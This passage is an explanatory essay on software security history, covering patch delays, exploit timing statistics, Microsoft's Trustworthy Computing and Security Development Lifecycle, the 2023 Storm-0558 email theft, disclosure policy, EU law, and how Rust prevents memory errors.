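A patch attempt in the 1Password study cost between two and three dollars. That included automatic checks but not the work of confirming that the patch was good, which is hard to automate. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code passed every automatic check but failed a manual review. The merely plausible patches from the research systems that Sistany cites would also be hard to verify automatically.

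### Windows of vulnerability

Developers usually have a patch ready by the time the public hears of a flaw. In Li and Paxson's sample, they had fixed 78.8% of all vulnerabilities and 88.1% of the severe ones by the day of disclosure. About a quarter of the vulnerabilities not fixed by then were still open a month later. Most of the delay users experience therefore comes after the patch exists.

The classic study of this delay is *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), on which the University of Maryland based its summary of three well-known vulnerabilities. The paper describes a computer as hardened when its owner has installed every security patch, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has got in. The window of vulnerability is the time a computer spends with a patch missing. Most computers alternate between hardened and vulnerable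 throughout their lives, as people discover new flaws and owners install the patches.

Their best example is phf, a small program that came with two popular web servers and let visitors look people up in a directory. Its programmers had tried to filter out dangerous input but forgot the character that starts a new line, which visitors could use to make the server run their own commands. Jennifer Myers published the flaw on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had explained how to correct it. In June, someone released a script that automated the attack. Break-ins did not rise much until August, six months after the correction, and they continued until November 1998.

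The figures come from victims' reports to the CERT Coordination Center. Many victims never noticed a break-in or preferred not to admit it, and people stop reporting an attack once it is no longer new. The real number of phf break-ins was therefore certainly higher, and the break-ins may have continued for longer than the figures show. Arbaugh and colleagues thought that administrators could never patch every machine at risk. In practice, attackers stop exploiting a vulnerability when people retire the affected machines or the attackers lose interest.

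Owners are still slow to patch. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, which owners have the most reason to fix quickly. The figures that Sistany quotes give a much shorter median of nine days, but they cover only the cases that teams had closed. By that measure, a team that fixes a quarter of its machines in nine days and never fixes the rest has a median of nine days.

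### Who has to install the patch

The delay nearly disappears when owners do not have to do anything. Browsers such as Chrome download their own updates and apply them at the next restart. With a hosted service, the maker updates its own computers, and customers may never know. In August 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that let a stranger enter a server as its administrator. According to AUSCERT (2026), an Australian security response team, Microsoft's list of affected versions included three that customers run on their own servers but not the hosted version, SharePoint Online. Microsoft may have already fixed the hosted version, or that version may never have had the flaw, but in either case its customers had nothing to install.

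Automatic updating only helps if the company sending the updates includes the patch. In December 2022, Google found attackers targeting the browser that Samsung puts on its phones. Samsung builds it on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and its newest version used a Chromium release from seven months earlier. Chrome had since received a fix for one of the flaws the attackers used, but Samsung customers who had installed every update were still open to attack.

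The same attack used a flaw in software for a graphics chip designed by ARM. ARM had released a patch in January 2022, when attackers were already known to be using the flaw, but Android did not include it in a security bulletin until June 2023, 17 months later. Another ARM flaw shows where the time goes:

- In July 2022, a researcher reported it to Android's security team.
- In August, the team decided that the flaw was specific to certain devices and passed it on to ARM.
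- In October, ARM fixed it.
- In November, Google found attackers using it.
- In April 2023, Android included the fix in a bulletin.

Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, found that ARM's fixes for other flaws had not reached phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo or Google itself. Several companies stood between the people who understood the flaws and the people who used the phones, and each could delay a patch. Until the patch arrived, a publicly known flaw was as useful to attackers as a secret one.

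Routers, firewalls and similar devices sit at the edge of an organisation's network, where attackers can reach them, and their owners may leave them unpatched for years. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 14 flaws in such devices among the 90 zero-days that Google tracked in 2025. They think the true number is higher, because most of these devices cannot run the software that detects intruders. Browsers accounted for fewer than 10% of the 90. Charrier and colleagues credit this partly to measures that make browsers harder to attack, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

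### How soon attackers arrive

The phf script appeared four months after the flaw became public. Attackers are much faster now. Several security companies measure the time from disclosure to the first known attack, each on the networks it monitors.

Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026), and that attackers exploited severe flaws in an average of three days (Townsend, 2026). CrowdStrike found that, among exploited flaws with published working attack code, attackers used 91% within 48 hours, and the fastest attack took 35 minutes (Cerrudo, 2026).

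CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for 332 exploited flaws, covering late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of the flaws, within two to seven days for 27%, and within eight to thirty days for 22%. The other 15% were attacked later or don't fit these categories. All three companies sell protection against these attacks, but their results broadly agree.

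According to CrowdSec's figures, an organisation that installs every patch after exactly one week is too late to beat the first attack on 63% of exploited flaws, and one that takes 87 days is too late for at least 85%. Late patching is still useful, because these studies record the first attack anywhere, and an ordinary organisation may not be attacked until much later, if at all. Most of the phf break-ins came long after the first one, and the worms of 2001 to 2004 also spread through machines whose owners had not installed available patches.

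Publishing a patch can help attackers. In open-source projects, anyone can read a fix as soon as a developer adds it to the code. Li and Paxson found that for more than half of the vulnerabilities they studied, the fix was visible over a week before the public announcement. Reading every change to a large project used to be tedious, but an AI model can do it cheaply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. According to Townsend, Rapid7 saw attackers use AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, although investigators can't always tell how an attacker prepared.

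Some attacks begin before a patch exists. Charrier and colleagues describe criminals who broke into companies through flaws in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a program for running a large company's finances and operations. They were exploiting the flaws by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch, so the patch could keep out later intruders but could not recover data already stolen. In late September the criminals began emailing executives, saying they had stolen company data and demanding money.

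### The flood of 2026

Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security counted at least 398 fixes in Microsoft's August update, and reported more than 1,400 in the October update in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. The October total is more than Microsoft had fixed in any previous full year.

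VulnCheck also found that the share of recorded flaws known to have been exploited has stayed near 1.4%, or 14 in every thousand. If those 14 follow CrowdSec's timing, attackers exploit about nine of them in the first week and another three by the end of the month.

This is the strongest evidence in the software record in favour of fixing later. In the break-even formula, *p* is the chance that a flaw does harm before it is repaired, and for most flaws it is evidently very small. It also makes sense for a busy security team to patch the flaws that attackers are using and leave most others for later. But the total number of flaws has doubled while the exploited share has stayed at 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too, and the team has to find them among twice as many flaws. The 1.4% also covers only detected attacks.

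The low average offers little reassurance to people who depend on someone else's code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers, so about 4% had a fix. Some of the reports were recent, and some may turn out to be unimportant. Still, Microsoft fixed more than six times as many flaws in a single month. Microsoft's staff were repairing the company's own products, while Anthropic had to rely on outside maintainers to fix the flaws it reported. Even after the maintainers write a patch, phone makers, administrators and router owners may have to act before it protects anyone.

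The weight to give the 1.4% figure depends on why it is so low. If most flaws are useless to attackers, it should stay low. If attackers have lacked the time and skill to use more of them, AI that makes exploits easier to write could raise it, and the flaws that people have sensibly put off fixing would become dangerous at the same time. So far the share has held steady while the number of recorded flaws doubled, which favours the first explanation, but this evidence covers only one year.

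## Case histories of vendors that began to build security in

Customers can choose which patches to install first, but they depend on the vendor to ship software with fewer flaws. Few large vendors have publicly changed their policy on preventing flaws before release. Microsoft has done so twice, in 2002 and again after 2023, and its engineers, customers and critics have left enough accounts for us to examine why.

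### Microsoft before the memo

Steve Lipner took over Microsoft's security response team at the end of the 1990s, when it consisted of him and one other person. In 2001 he also took charge of the Secure Windows Initiative, whose two or three members were originally supposed to review all the code in Windows. He calls this "a completely naive approach" in *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, an interview with Infosecurity Magazine.

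Christopher Budd, who joined Microsoft's security response team in April 2001, describes it in *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (BetaNews, 2012). The team belonged to the marketing group for Windows Server because no other part of the company saw the value of fixing reported vulnerabilities. Product groups resisted so often that the team kept a list of their usual excuses, including that nobody would find the flaw because nobody had found it so far.

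A *worm* is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers through a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server. Another worm, Nimda, attacked IIS in September. About a week later, John Pescatore of the analyst firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look into other web servers immediately. He argued that almost weekly patches made IIS expensive to own, and he expected more worms until Microsoft had completely rewritten it (Bekker 2001, *Gartner*). Microsoft's Windows division spent the next two weeks reviewing its security tools and holding conference calls with important customers (Cherry 2001, *Get Secure, Stay Secure*).

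In October, the team building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for programs and online services, stopped development after finding some worrying security flaws. It trained everyone and looked for more. Michael Howard, a security engineer who helped, tells the story in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). In December he spent two hours explaining vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, the company's chairman, and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had just published with a colleague. Gates had read it by the following Monday.

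### The memo and the halt

On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates emailed every full-time Microsoft employee to say that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. When the choice was between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the whole memo in *MS' highest priority must be security*.

Gates mentioned the previous year's viruses, the attacks of September 11 and the risk to Microsoft's reputation, but he wrote mostly about .NET. Microsoft wanted businesses and consumers to entrust their data to online services, and Gates thought they would do so only if they trusted the software. He still supported patching. He called Microsoft's speed in issuing fixes "unmatched" and asked for fixes that would reach customers automatically, but he also asked for designs that would produce far fewer flaws.

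Many outsiders were sceptical. The Register wondered whether the memo was a public relations "smokescreen". Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Swoyer (2002), in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, that users had long complained loudly while Microsoft patched individual programs and left the underlying architecture alone. Cherry (2002) wrote in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* that this was the company's third security initiative in a year, but thought it had a better chance because it came from the top.

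Microsoft then stopped ordinary work on Windows so that the whole division could train and look for flaws, a step that was harder to dismiss as publicity. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) described a one-month suspension, but Lipner says it lasted through February and March. Lipner's *Practical Assurance* reports that more than 8,000 developers, managers and testers took part.

Lipner remembers it as chaotic, with the organisers barely ahead of the people they were training. He thinks one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, because most developers are not good at that work. By the autumn they had found and fixed many flaws, and he judged Windows more secure.

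### Slammer and Blaster

The Slammer worm appeared on 25 January 2003, a year and ten days after the memo. It used a memory error in SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, and in a smaller version that other programs often installed. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public in July 2002, so owners had had six months to install it.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infection would grow to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Clogged networks slowed the worm, but it still infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to do damage, but its traffic led to cancelled flights, broken cash machines and interference with elections.

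Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that no administrator could react fast enough to stop such a worm, which meant the patch had to be installed before the attack.

The security work of 2002 could not protect these machines by itself either. Microsoft's SQL Server team had held its own security review, but the results went into a service pack, a bundle of fixes that customers also had to install. People who already own a product receive design improvements the same way they receive patches, with the same delays.

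Blaster followed in August 2003, less than a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and disabled hundreds of thousands of Windows computers. Windows Server 2003, the first version to go through the security review, also had that flaw. The Sasser worm appeared in the spring of 2004, 17 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In little more than a year, the time owners had to install a patch before a worm arrived had fallen from six months to under three weeks.

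### What the Security Development Lifecycle required

The 2002 halt was a single emergency effort late in the development of one version of Windows. In 2004, Lipner's group asked senior management to make the work permanent. Lipner recalls that the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, ended the meeting early by saying they were going to do it and wouldn't discuss it any more. The process, called the Security Development Lifecycle, took effect on 1 July.

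Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, set out what each product team had to do:

1. When planning a product, the team got an adviser from the central security team, who stayed with it until release.
2. During design, the team listed every part of the program that outsiders could reach, called its *attack surface*. It was supposed to turn off by default any feature that most customers would not use. It also wrote *threat models*, which are explained below.
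3. While writing the code, developers followed rules meant to prevent common mistakes. They read one another's code, scanned it with automatic tools and fed the program invalid input.
4. Once the program could do everything it was meant to, the team stopped to search it again, including old code that nobody had changed for the new version.
5. Two to six months before completion, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review.
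6. After release, the team investigated each reported vulnerability and used what it learned to improve its tools and training.

To write a threat model, the team lists what the program must protect, the ways someone could reach it, and what could go wrong in each case. An email program, for example, has to protect the user's files, and strangers can reach them by sending attachments. One threat is an attachment that runs its own instructions when the user opens it, and one countermeasure is to stop attachments from running. The developers then know which code to write most carefully, and the testers know what to attack.

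Lipner and Howard reported that, in the opinion of Microsoft's security team, threat models were the most important part of the process because they could prevent flaws that would otherwise have to be found. Lipner and Howard also reported early signs that the process reduced vulnerabilities, but considered conclusive claims premature.

The process applied to almost all software that handled personal data, connected to a network or was supplied to organisations, though games for very young children were exempt. Engineers working on software covered by the process had to take security training every year.

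Lipner and Howard said that penetration testing "is not the way to achieve security". If testers found many flaws in a nearly finished product, Microsoft was supposed to fix them and also return to the earlier step that had missed them. Lipner had worked on Air Force computer security in the early 1970s, when Schell and the Anderson panel were making a similar argument. But unlike Schell, Lipner and Howard did not expect any design to remove the need for patches. They thought developers would probably never ship software free of vulnerabilities, and that even if they did, someone would invent a new kind of attack.

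### Did customers force the change?

Customers bore most of the cost of the worms. *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002) reported an estimate of 5 billion dollars for the damage from Code Red and Nimda. Software licences generally freed the maker from liability, so Microsoft had little reason to count *H* in the break-even formula unless customers could make it pay in another way, such as by buying from someone else.

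John Gilligan, the chief information officer of the US Air Force, controlled a technology budget of $6 billion a year. In March 2002 he told Acohido that he had met Microsoft's senior executives and that the Air Force, a large customer, would give its business to whoever offered better security. Lipner replied for Microsoft, "Message received."

Acohido presents the Gates memo as a reaction to criticism from the Air Force and others. This may be right, but he does not say when Gilligan met the executives, and Gilligan made the threat public two months after the memo. However, Route Fifty's *Gilligan urges agencies to push for safer software* (October 2001) reports that Gilligan was already urging government agencies to demand more secure products and pay extra for them.

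The Air Force stayed with Microsoft and later signed a single agreement with it covering about 525,000 computers. Gilligan called security the "major driver", according to Lopez in *New agreement will strengthen network security*. The Air Force also asked Ballmer for a secure configuration of Windows XP, and Microsoft quickly agreed, as Schneier noted with some surprise in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*. So a big buyer got safer settings by asking, along with a way to send patches to every machine at once, which mattered because installing a patch had usually taken the Air Force months. Neither change reduced the number of flaws in Windows.

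The best financial evidence comes from the quarter in which Blaster struck. *Security Flaws Emerge As Business Shortcoming For Microsoft*, an Associated Press report carried by CRN, says that revenue Microsoft had booked from multi-year contracts but not yet counted as earnings fell by $768 million, about $450 million more than the company had expected. John Connors, the chief financial officer, said salespeople had been too busy helping customers secure their networks to close deals. *Security Dampens Microsoft Deals* (Galli, 2003) reports that Microsoft officials admitted security concerns had led to lost or delayed sales.

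But we can't attribute the whole shortfall to the worm. Connors also blamed an over-optimistic forecast and, according to CRN's *Microsoft CFO Says Security Concerns, Channel Reorg Hurt Quarter*, a reorganisation of the company's sales channels. In its formal financial statement, quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Reports First Quarter Earnings* (2003), Microsoft attributed the fall to weaker licensing and accounting effects. La Monica's *Microsoft beats the Street* (2003) reported that profit rose 28% to 2.6 billion dollars in the same quarter and sales of server software rose 15%. Boscov's, a department store chain, was moving many servers from Microsoft to Linux mostly to save money, though its chief information officer also said that Nimda had left "a bad taste".

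Blaster came 19 months after the memo, so lost sales from Blaster cannot explain the memo, although they may have helped Lipner's group win its meeting in 2004. In early 2002 Microsoft was responding to sales it feared losing, above all for .NET. Customers' threats to leave can influence a vendor in this way even if very few of them do.

### The theft of 2023

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 individual accounts on Microsoft's hosted service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. US investigators linked it to the Chinese government. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts, published the official inquiry, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*,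 in 2024.

When someone logs in to a service like this, an identity system gives them a token, a small piece of data signed with a secret key. Other parts of the service check the signature before letting the person in. Anyone who has the key can forge a token for any account on a service that accepts the key's signature. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016.

Two further failures made the key so useful. Microsoft should have retired it in March 2021, but staff still replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand. They stopped replacing them after this manual work contributed to a major outage that year, and they had no alarm for keys that were getting old. The key should also have worked only on consumer accounts. But at customers' request, Microsoft had put its lists of consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that had to tell them apart,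 so a consumer key could open business email.

The State Department's security staff noticed unusual activity in their email systems on 15 June. The next day, an alert they had written went off several times, and they contacted Microsoft, which had noticed nothing. The alert used a record of who had opened which emails. Microsoft provided this record only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

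Once it knew, Microsoft repaired the service quickly. By 3 July it had cancelled the key, corrected the software and replaced other keys. Unlike owners of SQL Server in 2003, customers did not have to install anything. But the spies already had the emails, and Microsoft could not be sure that it had fixed every weakness, because nine months later it still did not know how they had got the key. It published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it, but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

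The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It noted that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also quoted Gates's memo and suggested that Microsoft consider pausing new features until its security had substantially improved.

### Why Microsoft had to start again

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board published its report, and expanded it in May 2024, a month after the report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told employees to put security ahead of other priorities, much as Gates had in 2002.

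Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. If all 8,000 people in the 2002 halt worked on security for two full months, the new effort had already used more than twenty times as much labour. Microsoft had far more to protect by then, so this ratio does not measure how much extra work the delay caused. *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim to the largest security engineering effort in history, because Microsoft did not stop developing its main products this time.

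Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources. These figures show how much unnecessary exposure had built up at a company with a famous security programme. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives at their target, three close to it and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft measured all of this itself, and none of the figures is a count of successful attacks.

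The first programme did not prevent this, partly because it governed how Microsoft developed software, and the expired key was a failure in how Microsoft ran it. Microsoft knew about this gap by 2022, when Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, wrote that the company now had to operate software securely as well as write it. The age of the identity system for consumer accounts also contributed. Microsoft had designed it more than 20 years before the inquiry, and therefore before the Lifecycle became mandatory, and had never finished moving it to the automatic key replacement that its business system used.

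Neither point excuses the mix-up between consumer and business keys. That mistake was newer and occurred at the boundary between two systems, where threat modeling should focus. The process either did not cover this change or missed the problem.

Microsoft's priorities had also shifted. Gates had listed both availability and security as parts of Trustworthy Computing, apparently without expecting them to conflict, but in 2021 they did. Replacing keys had caused an outage that every customer could see. Staff chose to avoid another by leaving an old key in place, which caused no trouble that anyone noticed for two years. It is hard to prevent such a decision with a memo, because the person making it may not think of it as a choice between features and security.

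*Talent Isn't a Security Strategy*, a post on the blog Unmitigated Risk by an engineer who worked on Microsoft's browser in the 1990s, argues more generally that serious flaws appear in the gaps between teams. It also argues that companies forget why their safeguards exist as the people who lived through the last crisis retire, and then pursue passing audits instead of security. This fits the events of 2023, but it is one insider's opinion, and the theory that every programme eventually decays is hard to test.

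The attackers' skill is a weaker explanation. Storm-0558 had been active for more than twenty years, and investigators connect it to the thefts from Google and others in 2009 and from the security company RSA in 2011. But Microsoft had the same warning from such attacks as the other major cloud companies, all of which had worked to redesign their systems in response, according to the Board.

### Disclosure and patch speed

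In *The Injustice of Insecure Software*, Germanow, Wysopal and colleagues (2002) recall that in the late 1990s researchers often had to publish a flaw, and sometimes a working exploit, before the maker would fix it. By 2002 most makers had a team that issued patches quickly. The writers worked at @stake, a security consultancy where some of their colleagues had helped put this pressure on makers, so they had reason to exaggerate its success. Yet they acknowledged its limits, writing that it had produced "the penetrate-and-patch world of today". They still wanted software to be secure at release, and @stake sold help with that.

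Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a patch appearing at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Google's Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. According to Project Zero, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported to them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. This comparison has no control group, and vendors may have become faster for reasons other than the threat of disclosure.

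The law seems to have a similar effect. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) used a large US vulnerability database and vendors' own websites to study how long patches took. It found that vendors released patches faster under pressure from legislation, and that they fixed flaws that let attackers read or alter data faster than flaws that let them shut a system down.

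All these results are about how quickly makers patch flaws after release. A deadline doesn't reward a maker for avoiding flaws in the first place. It may even encourage the narrow patches that Project Zero complains about, since they are usually quicker to write.

### A pledge and a law

In May 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to influence design directly by asking software makers to sign its Secure by Design pledge. At the launch, 68 signed, including Microsoft. Signers had a year to show measurable progress on seven goals, including making a class of flaw less common in their products, reducing the use of default passwords, and getting customers to install more patches.

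More than 200 companies had signed the pledge by the end of 2024. But signing was voluntary, each company chose how to show its progress, and CISA could not penalise a company that fell short. Two of the officials who had led the campaign left the agency in spring 2025, around the time the first signatories' one-year period ended. The companies' own progress reports are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything, because a company already planning an improvement had good reason to sign.

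The European Union chose a binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The act takes effect in stages. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market, and similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

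From 11 December 2027, makers must build security into their products. They must assess the risks while designing a product and sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. A maker that breaks the main rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

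As of December 2026, the part of the Act that binds makers covers how they handle flaws after release, and nobody can yet know what the design rules will achieve. The Act also leaves most stand-alone cloud services to a different EU law, so much of it would probably not apply to a theft like the one in 2023 from a hosted email service.

### Comparing the explanations

Public failure is the explanation that best fits the timing of these changes. Gates wrote his memo four months after Nimda, and Microsoft announced its second programme five months after the email theft came to light. But other failures led to no comparable change. The Love Bug virus spread widely through Microsoft's email software in 2000, and The Register complained that it took "years of grinding public humiliation" to get one simple change to Outlook. The thefts of 2009 and 2011 did not lead Microsoft to redesign its identity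 system either.

Late 2001 was different because some engineers already had a plan. Howard had written a book, the .NET team had tried out a halt, and Lipner knew that a handful of reviewers could not check all of Windows. The worms got these engineers management's attention, though the engineers learned little from them about how to prevent flaws. Budd similarly describes the memo as ending the resistance and giving his team the power to act.

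Buyers probably mattered too, mostly because Microsoft feared losing sales. The effect of disclosure is the best measured, but the measurements are of patching. Law played little visible part in 2002. In 2023 the main outside influence was a government inquiry with no power to punish anyone. The second programme had begun before the inquiry reported, so the inquiry can at most have enlarged it.

We can't confidently separate these causes. The worms, Gartner's advice, the September 11 attacks, Gilligan's first appeals and the .NET halt all happened within about six months. Much of what we know about that period comes from people who ran the programme and were proud of it, often speaking ten or twenty years later. Microsoft is also in this history because it changed, so a proper test would start with a list of companies that suffered equally bad failures, including those that apologised, issued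 a patch and carried on as before.

Microsoft was also unusually dominant and rich. Budd estimates that his colleagues were responsible for protecting about 90% of the people on the internet, and the company held $51.6 billion in cash by September 2003. It could stop work on its main product for two months without much fear of losing customers. A smaller company with close competitors would take a much greater risk by doing the same.

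## Before-and-after comparisons of software built to be secure

Microsoft adopted its Security Development Lifecycle after worms had embarrassed it and large customers had threatened to leave. The usual way to test whether the process worked is to count the known vulnerabilities in a product before and after the change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a paper on how companies protect AI systems, reports the most quoted figures. Vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between the database programs SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005.

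### Windows before and after the process

Windows XP came out in 2001, before the Gates memo. Vista, which Microsoft developed under the new process, reached businesses in late 2006. Jeff Jones, a security strategist at Microsoft, counted the flaws that became public in each version's first year, and his colleague Austin Wilson published the totals in *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*. The table lists these totals with three other counts, all by Microsoft. A "bulletin" in the table is an announcement of a fix.

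| What Microsoft counted | Period | Earlier product | Later product | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaws, Windows XP and Vista | First year of each | 122 | 66 | 46% |
| Fixed flaws, Windows XP Service Pack 2 and Vista | 2007 | 56 | 45 | 20% |
| Serious bulletins, Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days of each | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Flaws, Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First two and a half years of each | 84 | 49 | 42% |

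The first row compares 2001 with 2006, so it may partly reflect five years of progress across the industry. After readers complained about this, Jones produced the second row, which Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count* describes. It compares Vista with XP Service Pack 2, the version of XP most people were using in the same year. But Service Pack 2 had greatly improved XP's security, and people had already spent six years finding XP's flaws, so this comparison may understate what the process achieved. Another Microsoft article put Vista on track for about 50% fewer flaws than Service Pack 2, so the company's own figures for these two products differ.

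The results in the Windows Server rows, which come from two Microsoft announcements, depend heavily on the measure and the period. One bulletin can cover many flaws, so a company can halve its bulletin count by grouping its fixes differently. Many flaws take years to be found, so a count that stops after 320 days misses most of them. The 42% figure is probably the more reliable of the two.

Nobody knows how hard people looked for flaws in each version. John Pescatore of Gartner pointed out in Computerworld's *Microsoft: Vista 'most secure Windows'* that companies were slow to switch to Vista, which gave attackers less reason to study it. Hermansen (2007), an outside critic, objected in *6 Month Vista Vuln Report, Debunked* that Jones left out flaws Microsoft had fixed without announcing them. That would make the totals too low, but it would change the percentages only if the share of flaws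 Microsoft fixed quietly differed between versions.

Pescatore, who had harshly criticized Microsoft in 2001, called Vista a major improvement on XP. Microsoft's web server improved too. Lipner and Howard reported that the version in Windows Server 2003 needed one security bulletin in its first two years, for a component that customers had to choose to install.

A count of flaws also leaves out measures that limit the damage from each one. In 12 of the 23 bulletins for Vista up to January 2008, Microsoft said the flaw was less harmful to people who used their computers without administrator rights, which Vista made easier. Wilson also reported 60% fewer malware infections on Vista than on XP Service Pack 2 in the first half of 2007. Early Vista buyers may have been more careful than average or had newer computers, so we can't credit the whole difference to the software.

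### SQL Server and its rival

The best evidence about SQL Server comes from outside Microsoft. David Litchfield's *Which database is more secure?* (2006) lists the flaws that outside researchers had found in Microsoft's and Oracle's databases since December 2000 and the companies had fixed. Litchfield had found many of them himself.

His list has 42 flaws in SQL Server for 2002, three for 2003 and none after that. SQL Server 2005 had none in its first year. Oracle fixed 87 flaws in its database in 2006 alone, 34 of which affected its newest version. Litchfield said that good researchers were examining SQL Server 2005 and finding nothing, and he named the Security Development Lifecycle as by far the most important reason. He was plainly exasperated with Oracle, but the comparison is useful because the same community of researchers was searching both products. Jones later compared Vista with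 Mac OS X and two versions of Linux as well, but Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle told Computerworld that those systems differed in too many ways for the counts to mean much.

The dates complicate his explanation, because the flaws had almost stopped by 2003, more than two years before SQL Server 2005 went on sale. Microsoft had spent part of 2002 searching the already released SQL Server 2000 for flaws, and it released the fixes in Service Pack 3. According to Microsoft, it issued 13 bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 15 months before that service pack and three in the 15 months after. So a good part of the improvement seems to have come from a thorough retrofit, and SQL Server 2005 presumably inherited the cleaner code.

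The clean record ended in July 2008, when Microsoft (2008) fixed four flaws in a bulletin that covered SQL Server 2005, SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 7.0. SQLServerCentral's *The First One*, a blog post by a user of the program, calls them the first in SQL Server 2005 in nearly three years. Since the bulletin also covered versions that predate the process, some of the flaws had probably gone unnoticed in every review.

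A tester can remove some of the doubt about search effort by searching two versions equally hard. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner cites fuzz tests by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky that found significantly fewer vulnerabilities after the change. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that Microsoft's process worked, but its effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. Because the process combined training, reviews, tools and new default settings, these counts don't show how much each contributed.

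### How Rust prevents memory errors

Android, Google's operating system for phones, offers a cleaner test because its developers made one main change, aimed at one class of flaw.

One kind of memory error is writing thirty characters into a space meant for twenty. Another is using memory after releasing it for reuse. Suppose a messaging app stores a photo in memory, along with a note of which code should display it. When the user deletes the photo, the app releases that memory, but another part of the app still has the photo's address. The next message to arrive is stored in the same place. If the app then tries to display the old photo, it reads part of the new message as the note, so whoever sent the message can choose what code runs next.

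The older languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid such mistakes. In Rust, a newer language, every piece of data has one owner, and other parts of the program can only borrow it. The compiler rejects any program in which a borrowed address might outlast the data, so the developer has to correct the messaging app before it can run. The compiler can't always rule out an overflow, because nobody knows how long a message will be until it arrives. Rust therefore checks the length then, and if thirty characters arrive for a space of twenty, the program stops before it overwrites anything.

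Some code, such as code that controls hardware directly, cannot follow all of Rust's safety rules. Developers have to mark this code as "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked unsafe.

### Memory errors in Android

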